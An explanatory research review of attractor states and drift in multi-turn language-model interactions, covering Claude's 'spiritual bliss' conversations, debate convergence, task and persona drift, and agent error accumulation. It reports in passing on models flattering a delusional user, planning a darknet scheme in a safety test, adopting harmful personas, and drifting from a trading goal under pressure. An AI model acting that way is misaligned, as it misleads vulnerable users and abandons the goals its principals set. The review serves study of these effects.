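Some of these results depend heavily on the clustering method. When Kaplanski used 12 clusters, 16 percent of runs in the loop with limited history moved to the new cluster after a 400-token insertion and stayed there. The figure was 10 percent with four clusters and 39.5 percent with a method that chooses the number of clusters from the density of the data. With 12 clusters but only the latest reply embedded, instead of the last 4,000 characters, it was 27 percent. All four figures are below half, so the conclusion that most runs do not settle in the new cluster is more reliable than any one percentage.

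It is also unclear whether the 12 clusters are separate basins. In a larger set of undisturbed append runs, the density-based method produced only one or two big groups, so many switches between the 12 clusters may be movements within one region. In a separate AI model's assessment of samples from the clusters, they differed mainly in style, such as sentimental narrative or technical tutorial, and less in topic.

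Kaplanski also tested how early a run's final cluster becomes predictable. From the state at step 10, a simple classifier predicted the final cluster correctly in 90 percent of paraphrase runs, but accuracy fell to 60 percent on kinds of starting text it had not seen in training. For the append loop, accuracy fell only from 80 to 73 percent. Much of the early "commitment" in the paraphrase loop therefore reflects the starting text, which paraphrasing preserves. This agrees with the weak attraction that Perez and colleagues measured for rephrasing.

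The update rule is why a replace loop almost always switches when a passage overwrites its state. The update rule and the instruction together set the length of a paraphrase cycle, as the three-step cycle shows. The strong bias toward a few wordings comes from the model, and several models seem to share it, since alternating among them did not break the cycle.

The clearest evidence of how the model affects these loops comes from experiments that change only the model. Perez and colleagues ran the same chains with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B. The instruction-tuned versions had attractors at shorter lengths and higher reading difficulty. They measured length in characters and difficulty with a formula based on sentence length and hard words, so neither result depends on an embedding or on clusters.

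## Conversations between models and the states they settle into

When two language models talk to each other, they form an append loop in which each model's reply becomes part of the text that the other continues. If the opening prompt sets no task, the direction of the conversation depends mostly on the models' own tendencies.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported on such conversations in the system card it released with Claude Opus 4. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". The copies typically exchanged greetings, discussed consciousness, and then thanked and praised each other profusely. Later they wrote about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words and emoji, and some of the last turns contained only a phrase such as "[Perfect stillness]". Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

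### What the 2025 figures count

The card's best-known figure, 90 to 100 percent, is the share of conversations that quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the models' own existence, not the share that ended in bliss. For the later stage, Anthropic wrote only that most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by turn 30. Some later accounts merge the two stages. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, for example, gives about 100 percent for bliss.

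In automated safety tests that gave the model a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 percent of interactions entered the bliss state within 50 turns. In one of them, the model began by planning a darknet network and cryptocurrency transfers, and ended with lines such as "The gateless gate stands open". Bliss was much rarer when the model had a task, even with more turns to reach it. The tests also differed in other ways, including the conversation partner, so the task may not explain the whole gap.

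Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 free conversations of 30 turns. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. The emoji averages are less informative because a single conversation can skew them. A spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses.

### The end state changes with the model

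Anthropic compared several models in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). Each model had 200 30-turn conversations with a copy of itself, after some version of the prompt "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

The most common topic varied by model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.6, the most common topic was whether the exchange was a performance (46 percent). For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50 percent), and for Mythos Preview it was the model's uncertainty about its own experiences (50 percent).

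The way conversations ended also changed between models. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1 ended in bliss 32 percent of the time, but no conversations did from the 4.5 generation onward. Sonnet 4.6 conversations ended with the copies exchanging single emoji 66 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 conversations did so 57 percent of the time. With Mythos Preview, 55 percent ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end.

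However, a model can stop showing bliss in this test and still have the tendency. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) compared conversations between two copies of a model with monologues by one copy. Claude Opus 4.5 showed spiritual behavior in 5 percent of the conversations and 98 percent of the monologues. The monologue rate fell to 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7 and 3.5 percent for Opus 4.8, although other monologue prompts could bring the behavior back. Korpman reports similar results for models from other companies.

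Mythos Preview behaved differently when its partner was a user who sent only the word "hi" again and again. The first seven or so replies were confused. The model then started a project of its own, often a serial story with a growing cast of animals, and developed it for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". Its long conversations with a copy of itself, in which it wrote about uncertainty, could also shrink to emoji.

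"Attractor" may be too strong a word for these endings. Models that are exchanging emoji at turn 30 might move on to something else by turn 60, which would make the exchange only metastable. Showing attraction would also require interrupting a settled conversation, for instance with a question about tax law, and seeing whether it returned to the same state.

### Debates between different models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied debates instead of free conversations. Two models discussed one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one arguing for a claim and the other against it. In "self-play" both were copies of the same model, and in "mixed play" they were different models. Mixed play used seven models.

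Ko and Geiping tracked debates by converting each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracting the average embedding for its topic, so that the result reflected the model more than the subject. When each model talked to a copy of itself, the models' paths began in the same region and moved apart over the turns. Repeated runs with different random seeds ended in similar places, and the models also separated when both copies had a neutral role.

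Ko and Geiping also computed a separation score for the final messages. For each model, they took the average squared distance from its endpoints to those of the nearest other model and divided it by the spread of its own endpoints. All eight models in this comparison scored above 1, which the paper treats as evidence of separate basins. But the score is above 1 for any data. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals

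spread of A + spread of B + (distance between their centers)²

so dividing it by the spread of A always gives more than 1. Two groups with the same center and the same spread score exactly 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated runs are better evidence that each model has its own region.

In mixed play, partners usually became more alike. Their final messages were on average 23.6 percent closer together than the same two models' final messages in self-play. The figure was 68 percent for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up slightly farther apart. Some of this similarity may arise because two messages from one debate tend to mention the same examples.

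To find out which partner moved more, Ko and Geiping measured how far model A had shifted toward B's usual endpoint:

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here m is A's endpoint when it debates B, and s_A and s_B are the two models' self-play endpoints on the same topic. The value of α is 0 if A ends at its own self-play endpoint and 1 if it ends at B's.

Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average α of 0.27. It also pulled each of its five partners more than they pulled it, though the difference in α ranged from 0.54 with Nemotron, an Nvidia model, to only 0.04 with Qwen 3.5. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with an α of 0.67, but it appears in only one of the published pairs, with another OpenAI model, so this is weak evidence that it is easily influenced in general.

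The values of α also need a baseline, because α is positive on average even if B has no influence and A's endpoint only varies from run to run. Random error in the self-play endpoint s_A causes this, since s_A appears in both factors of the numerator. With no influence from B, α is about one third if the variance of each model's endpoint equals the squared distance between the two models' centers. Some of the apparent pull may therefore be chance, and a model whose endpoints vary more will look more malleable.

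A separate measurement gives firmer evidence of influence. Another AI model scored every message for traits such as flattery and agreement. In self-play, Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, scoring 0.33 against 0.12 for the next-highest model. Its partners also did this more when talking with Haiku than in their own self-play. Anthropic had found the same tendency in Haiku's free conversations, so the trait appears with or without an assigned topic.

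### How a small bias could grow

The writer Scott Alexander proposed an explanation for the bliss state that Ko and Geiping summarize: each copy returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and the effect compounds. The simplest model of this is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

where x(t) measures how strongly the message at turn t expresses some theme, such as spirituality, with 0 as neutral. The number a is the share of the previous message's level that carries over, and b is the push that the model adds on its own. Real models respond to the whole conversation and not just the last message, so this is a simplification.

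This has the same form as the line that Perez and colleagues fitted to chains of texts, so if a is not 1, the fixed point is x* = b/(1 − a). Each turn multiplies the distance from it by a. With b = 0.1 and a neutral start, two values of a give very different conversations:

| Turn | a = 0.8 (stable) | a = 1.2 (unstable) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 19 |
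| 30 | 0.50 | 118 |

In the stable case, the conversation settles at 0.5 almost regardless of how it starts. Even one that starts at 2 is within 0.003 of that level by turn 30. In the unstable case, the fixed point is at −0.5, and conversations move away from it. One that starts at −0.6 falls to about −24 by turn 30. Such growth cannot continue forever, because there is a limit to how spiritual a message can be. The end state then depends on whatever stops the growth, while a and b determine only its direction and speed.

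A small push can also have a large effect without instability. With a = 0.98, the same b leads to a final level of 5, but the conversation is still less than halfway there at turn 30.

Scoring every message makes the two cases easy to tell apart. Each change in x is a times the previous one, so the changes shrink from turn to turn in the stable case (0.1, 0.08, 0.064) and grow in the unstable one (0.1, 0.12, 0.144). Anthropic's tables give totals for whole conversations, so one can't calculate a from them. Ko and Geiping tracked the model's own position on the debate topic turn by turn, on a scale from 1 to 5. When neither copy had a side to defend, this position leveled off at a different value for each model and did not go to an extreme. The stable case therefore fits opinions better, but this is little evidence about gratitude or spirituality, which may grow differently.

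Amplification is also not needed to explain the first step. In the sample transcripts, Opus 4 asks its partner about consciousness in the first message, before there is anything to amplify. Amplification could still help explain the later move from philosophy to gratitude and bliss.

### Character, agreement and the missing exit

The recursion doesn't explain where b comes from. It may come from the character that a model acquires in training. This explanation fits the differences between models well, and the best example is Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation. But successive Claude models also differ in their data, size and training methods. A cleaner experiment would train one base model toward several characters and let copies of each one talk. If character is responsible, the end states should differ even though everything else is the same. Ko and Geiping, like Anthropic,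 have so far compared only finished models.

Agreement could reinforce itself, because a model that receives praise tends to return it. If the bliss state depended on an agreeable partner, it should be rare when the partner is absent or critical. Korpman's monologues are evidence against this for Opus 4.5, which showed spiritual behavior far more often alone than with a copy of itself. They don't rule the idea out entirely, because a model writing a monologue can still agree with its own earlier sentences. Mythos Preview also produced increasingly elaborate stories without praise, when the user wrote only "hi". In the debates, Grok had the lowest agreement score (0.12) and Nemotron a very high one (0.84), yet both developed a recognizable style. A conversation therefore doesn't need agreement to settle into a pattern, but agreement may still have contributed to the pattern in Opus 4. Pairing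 Opus 4 with a partner that politely disagrees would test this.

The models also had no task and no way to leave, which may matter. When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other as before, but typically had not reached the spiritual stage. This result is hard to interpret because bliss usually came later, so stopping that early would prevent it whatever its cause. A better experiment would let the copies leave only once the bliss had begun. If they then left at once, that would suggest the bliss came from having to continue a conversation that had run its course.

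Copies of Mythos Preview exchanged goodbyes and discussed their failure to stop, which is more direct evidence that the models had no way to end the conversation. Anthropic also noticed that some conversations began with an invented task, which the models dropped within a few turns. Across models, the conversations then moved toward an ending or into repetitive loops.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence suggests that they account for different things. The lack of a task or an exit helps explain why so many conversations become repetitive, since this happened with models with very different habits. It cannot explain why Opus 4.1 wrote about infinity while Opus 4.6 sent a single emoji, a difference that most likely comes from their training. We won't know how much amplification adds until someone estimates *a* from individual messages.

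### Whether anyone saw these states coming

Anthropic described the bliss state as "unexpected" and wrote that it had not trained the model for it. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* (2025), an interview with Anthropic researchers, the person who set up the experiments recalls noticing the pattern while reading the transcripts and calls it "quite startling". Anthropic also reported in the card that other Claude models had shown the same state. Someone who knew this could have guessed that Opus 4 would too, by extrapolating from its predecessors rather than from a theory of dynamics.

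Extrapolating from one Claude model to the next soon failed, because bliss disappeared from the two-copy test in the 4.5 generation. That test was also a poor guide to the monologues, where Opus 4.5 showed the behavior almost every time. After the first results, it was reasonable to expect that long, aimless conversations would become repetitive. The Mythos Preview card reports emoji exchanges and circular goodbyes as findings, but gives no advance forecast of the form the repetition would take.

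The abstract of *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (ICML 2026) describes the patterns in debates as predictable. They are predictable in the sense that a model's self-play endpoint gives some indication of where it will end up with a partner. But the endpoints in mixed play lay well off the line between the two models' self-play endpoints. The sideways displacement averaged between 0.73 and 0.89 of the line's length, depending on the model, which is more than any model's average movement along the line. Random variation accounts for some of this. The study also described how the self-play and mixed endpoints relate only after measuring both, and did not first publish a forecast for new pairs.

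Ko and Geiping mention one result that comes closer. In a 2026 forum post, Bricknell described several distinct end states in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, and could predict which one a conversation would reach from the input the model received. This method does not predict what states a new model will have.

Researchers could use the recursion to forecast an end state. They would score the first ten turns of a new model's conversations, estimate a and b, and publish the expected level at turn 30 before running the conversations that far. Perez and colleagues made similar estimates for their chains. For conversations, the forecast would have to be more accurate than guessing that turn 30 will look like turn 10.

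## Drift in long conversations

Researchers use the word "drift" for three different things. A model may lose its task, for example by going over a word limit that it kept to at first. It may lose its persona, which for most chatbots is that of a helpful assistant. Or it may keep repeating its own earlier behavior, such as refusing a question partly because it refused the one before. A chatbot can stay polite and helpful while forgetting the word limit, so each kind of drift needs its own measure:

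| Kind of drift | What to measure | Value if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the task | Score on the task, minus the score when the user gives all instructions in one message | 0 |
| Losing the persona | Position of the hidden state along a direction that separates the assistant from other characters | Same as in ordinary assistant replies |
| Repeating earlier behavior | Probability of the behavior if it occurred at the previous turn, minus its probability if it did not | 0 |

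### A theory of bounded drift

People often expect small errors to accumulate, so that a model strays further from its task with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead levels off. At each turn, they give the same conversation to a test model and to a reference model, GPT-4.1, which stands in for behavior that stays true to the goal. They compare the two models' next-token probabilities, q and p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

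D = Σ q(y)·ln(q(y)/p(y)), summed over all tokens y

D is zero if the two models agree exactly. From turn to turn, it follows

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is a systematic pull, η is random noise of size at most ε, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g lowers D when D is high and raises it when D is low, D fluctuates around an equilibrium D*.

Dongre and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the first, an eight-turn writing task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within 100 to 200 words. Each turn added a request that conflicted with these rules, such as including a personal anecdote. In the second, τ-bench, the model played an airline or shop customer with a fixed goal.

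Divergence showed no runaway growth in either setting. In τ-bench, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 percent and raised another AI model's rating of the replies from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The ratings are better evidence that reminders help, because a model can differ from GPT-4.1 without making a mistake.

Divergence can also miss drift. GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation as the test model, so if the conversation has drifted from the original goal, both models may continue it in the same way, which keeps D low. GPT-4.1 also receives the goal itself, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

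### Why a negative slope proves little

To show that something pulls D back, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the turn-to-turn changes in the writing task:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

They read a negative slope b as a restoring force and estimated the equilibrium as −a/b:

| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with itself | No | −0.96 | 1.8 |
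| GPT-4.1, compared with itself | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 |

The slope is negative even if nothing pulls D back, because Dₜ appears on both sides of the equation. Suppose a coin toss sets D to 10 or 20 at every turn. After a 20, the next change is 0 or −10, so it averages −5, and after a 10 it averages +5. The slope is therefore (−5 − 5)/(20 − 10) = −1, although each value is independent of the last. A gradual return to equilibrium would give a slope between −1 and 0.

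Short series produce negative slopes on average even for a random walk, which has no equilibrium. Let D start at 0 and go up or down by 1 at each of three steps. For the sequence up, down, up, the values before each step are 0, 1 and 0, and the fitted slope of step against value is −2. The slope is 0 for up, up, up, and −1 for the other two sequences that begin with a step up. Sequences that begin with a step down give the same slopes, so the average is −1, although the true slope is 0. With seven steps, as in an eight-turn conversation, the average over all 128 sequences is −0.57. The bias arises because a value counts as high only relative to the rest of its series, and it would not have been among the highest if the walk had kept rising.

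Four of the six published slopes are between −0.96 and −1.25, close to what independent noise would give. Each line also seems to have been fitted to just seven points, since all six published rank correlations between D and its change are multiples of 1/28, as they would be for seven points.

The slope of −2.44 means that each turn multiplies a deviation from equilibrium by 1 − 2.44 = −1.44, so a deviation of 1 becomes −1.4, then 2.1, then −3.0. The fixed point repels nearby trajectories, as in the logistic map beyond r = 3. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 20.4 to 17.6, but according to the fitted line, the model would not stay near 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimate rose with reminders.

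The theory's error bound also fails in the case that matters most for reminders. It states that

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ·|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. Dongre and colleagues say that reminders lower the equilibrium if δ̄ exceeds ε, but the last term is then negative. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the right side approaches −2, and no distance can be less than that. For a linear recursion, a constant reminder δ lowers the equilibrium by δ/(1 − λ), and noise keeps D within ε/(1 − λ) of it in the long run. A reminder at only two turns lowers D temporarily, and the effect then shrinks by a factor of λ per turn.

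Eight to ten turns are also too few to show a long-run limit. Without reminders, the noise in the 70B model's divergence was about 4.3 per turn, so a linear trend estimated from eight turns has a standard error of about 0.7 per turn. A trend of that size would add 70 over 100 turns. Dongre and colleagues also plot the running average, which looks steadier than the data because each new turn changes the average less. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that cumulative measures of conversations carry earlier turns forward and can make evidence look stronger than it is.

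These objections do not show that drift grows without limit. A constant difference between two models plus random noise would explain the data just as well without a restoring force.

### The loss when instructions arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions, such as a math problem or a request for code, into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, task scores were on average 39 percent lower than when the user gave the whole instruction at once. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95 percent of the original performance, so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

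Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best runs scored 16 percent lower, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often answered before they had all the information and later relied too heavily on those answers.

This loss does not look like gradual drift. In a smaller test with two GPT-4o models, Laban and colleagues split the same instructions into two to eight pieces. Two pieces were enough to cause the loss, and splitting the instructions further made little difference.

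Repeating the instructions helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction, 90.9 with the instruction split into pieces but sent in one message, and 59.1 with one piece sent per turn. When the user restated every piece in a final message, the score rose to 76.6. That message contained everything the model needed, so the remaining gap of about 14 points from the single-message score probably came from the earlier conversation. Restating all earlier pieces at every turn is more realistic, because the last turn usually isn't known in advance, but it raised the score only to 65.3.

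*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss to misunderstanding between user and model rather than to a lack of ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to match their own single-message answers when the information was spread over several messages, and the models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. The loss therefore depends on training and is not an inevitable result of how transformers process long text.

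Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found losses from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users changed their requests during the conversation, which lowered accuracy by up to about 30 percent.

### Errors in long agent runs

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a code editor. Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if the model does not get worse along the way. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, give the example of an agent that makes each of four repairs correctly 80 percent of the time. If the repairs are independent, it completes all four with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. Only a lower success rate would suggest that earlier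 work makes later work harder. They propose measuring the difference as

Γ = ln(expected success/observed success)

If the agent completes all four repairs only 10 percent of the time, Γ is about 1.4.

Some measurements show an effect of this kind. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when they started each fix from correct code, but only 36.5 percent when they built on their own earlier changes. Damage to the code from those changes contributes to this gap, as does any effect of the growing conversation.

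*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates the effect of the conversation by varying the share of errors in a model's earlier answers and measuring accuracy at a fixed later turn. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were just as susceptible, at least without a thinking mode.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly small or older models on tasks with up to 32 steps. A constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than a linear decline or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But within long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, so the chance of failure was not constant. An early arithmetic mistake can also make every later balance wrong, even if the model's behavior does not change. Mittal's projections to other benchmarks are unreliable. The paper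 states that an eight-step task would succeed 42 percent of the time, but its average success rate of 0.61 per step implies about 2 percent.

In Mittal's experiments, giving the models a shorter history made the decline steeper. This is evidence that context length is not the only cause, although the shorter history also removed information the models may have needed.

Some agents fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that most runs of capable models make a profit in Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, but every model has some runs that fall into a "meltdown" and rarely recover. These breakdowns have no clear relation to how full the context window is.

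Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models trade stocks with instructions to maximize profit while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5·(S − M)/B

where S is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M the money in stocks that work against it, and B the total budget. All the newer models stayed close to zero for 30 steps, but several began to drift when they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already done so. GPT-5.1 resisted most consistently.

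In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps. The models then followed either the old goal or the new one almost perfectly and rarely mixed the two, so an average drift of 0.5 would describe almost no individual run.

### Carryover from earlier replies

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied how long a behavior persists once it appears. They recorded whether each reply contained a refusal, a hallucination or sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them), and treated the record as a Markov chain with two states, present and absent. Their measure is the trace of the transition matrix:

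Tr = P(present | present) + P(absent | absent)

The trace (Tr) is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference and 2 if the behavior never changes. The third measure in the opening table is Tr − 1. Averaged over three open models, the trace was about 1.6 for refusal, 1.1 to 1.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for hallucination.

Simhi and colleagues also averaged the hidden states at the start of replies that showed the behavior, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 28 degrees for the other behaviors. Across models and datasets, larger angles went with larger traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They call this a "geometric trap".

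The order of the questions offers a simpler explanation for much of the persistence. Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that neighbors were similar in meaning. Suppose half of a conversation's topics are dangerous, and the model refuses 90 percent of questions about those topics and 10 percent of questions about the rest. If neighboring questions always share a topic, the trace is 1.64, even if the model has no memory. Shuffling the questions would lower the trace to 1. In the experiment, shuffling weakened the persistence but left the angles about the same, so a large angle is not enough to trap a model.

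Simhi and colleagues ran a better test on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the question fixed and varying the preceding behavior. The traces calculated from their published probabilities are 1.05 and 1.17 for the two refusal datasets and average 1.10 over all six datasets, compared with 1.31 in the main experiment. Earlier replies seem to affect later ones, but much less than the main result suggests.

Li and colleagues took finished conversations in which users had revealed a task in pieces, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. This raised the average score by only 0.027, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 for choosing software commands and fell by 0.133 for writing code. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers but made 15 percent of the correct ones wrong.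 A model's earlier replies can therefore contain useful work as well as mistakes, and deleting them all does not help on every task.

### Persona drift and the assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant persona inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded hidden states while each model played up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The assistant axis is the model's average hidden state when it responds as the normal assistant minus its average when it plays the characters. Projecting a reply's hidden state onto this axis measures how assistant-like the model is in that reply.

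In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned them about their consciousness. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. Their regression did not include the previous position, so it does not test this directly. If they are right, the persona drifts mainly because the conversation changes, and the user's messages act as control inputs. In one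 example, Qwen played a broker of insider information. Ordinary requests for explanations brought it back toward the assistant, and it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. Lu and colleagues see an "Assistant attractor" here, but the return may have been just a response to the ordinary questions.

To prevent drift, they tested activation capping, which changes a hidden state h only if its projection onto the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

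h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and v has length 1, capping raises a projection of 3 to 5 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. Capping in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent on prompts designed to make the model adopt a harmful persona. It did not lower performance on four tests of ability. For gradual drift, the evidence consists of a few replayed conversations, in which the capped models gave safer replies to the same user messages.

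In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift in real coding sessions. They copied a session at several points and asked each copy a question such as what its favorite programming language was. An AI judge rated how much each answer sounded like a standard assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the score after the real session. In one long session, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models.

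Length alone cannot explain the gap between the session and the filler, because the two are equally long. This bears on a common explanation of drift, that the system prompt receives less attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier research that suggested this explanation and found significant drift within eight rounds. Across 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and later shrank slightly. It hardly changed when the software replaced older text with a summary. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because five AI judges disagreed even on whether the average was positive.

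A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all models close to the top score. But the reminder included the statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which largely answers the question about its favorite programming language. On new tests of output format, an unrelated exchange with the same structure worked as well, so the reminder does not specifically correct persona drift.

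### Telling different kinds of drift apart

Three simple models describe how drift might develop. In saturating drift, every conversation approaches a level M, with Dₜ = M(1 − λᵗ). In steady growth, Dₜ = ct. In a sudden switch, each conversation stays at 0 until it jumps to M, with a chance h of jumping at every turn. The average over many switching conversations is M(1 − (1 − h)ᵗ), which is exactly the saturating curve with λ = 1 − h. The table uses M = 10, λ = 0.9, h = 0.1 and c = 0.65:

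| Turn | Saturating: each conversation | Switching: average | Switching: share that has jumped | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 41% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 65% | 6.5 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 96% | 19.5 |

Researchers can easily tell saturating drift from switching drift by looking at individual runs, but never from averages, however long the experiment. At turn 10, every saturating conversation is near 6.5, while every switching one is at 0 or 10. Steady growth looks much like the other two for ten turns and becomes obvious only later.

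The evidence so far does not favor a single model. The losses that Laban and colleagues measured appear within two turns and then barely grow, which resembles very fast saturation. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third and then roughly leveled off, though this may be because follow-up questions are harder. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) reports a more gradual decline. Over eight turns, 40 to 73 percent of programming tasks lost some behavior that had worked before, and later turns rarely restored it. This gradual decline could still be an average over many sudden breaks. The Vending-Bench meltdowns and the all-or-nothing choice of goals fit switching best.

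To tell the models apart, researchers would need to start many runs from the same opening, continue them for a hundred turns or more, and publish each run's score at each turn. They could keep the test's difficulty constant by asking the same question each time on a copy of the conversation, as Ding and colleagues did. They could then insert a passage into some runs to push them off course, and compare them with undisturbed runs. If drift saturates, the difference should shrink by a factor of λ per turn. If drift is a random walk, the difference would persist. If the system has two stable states, runs would recover from a small push but not from a large one.
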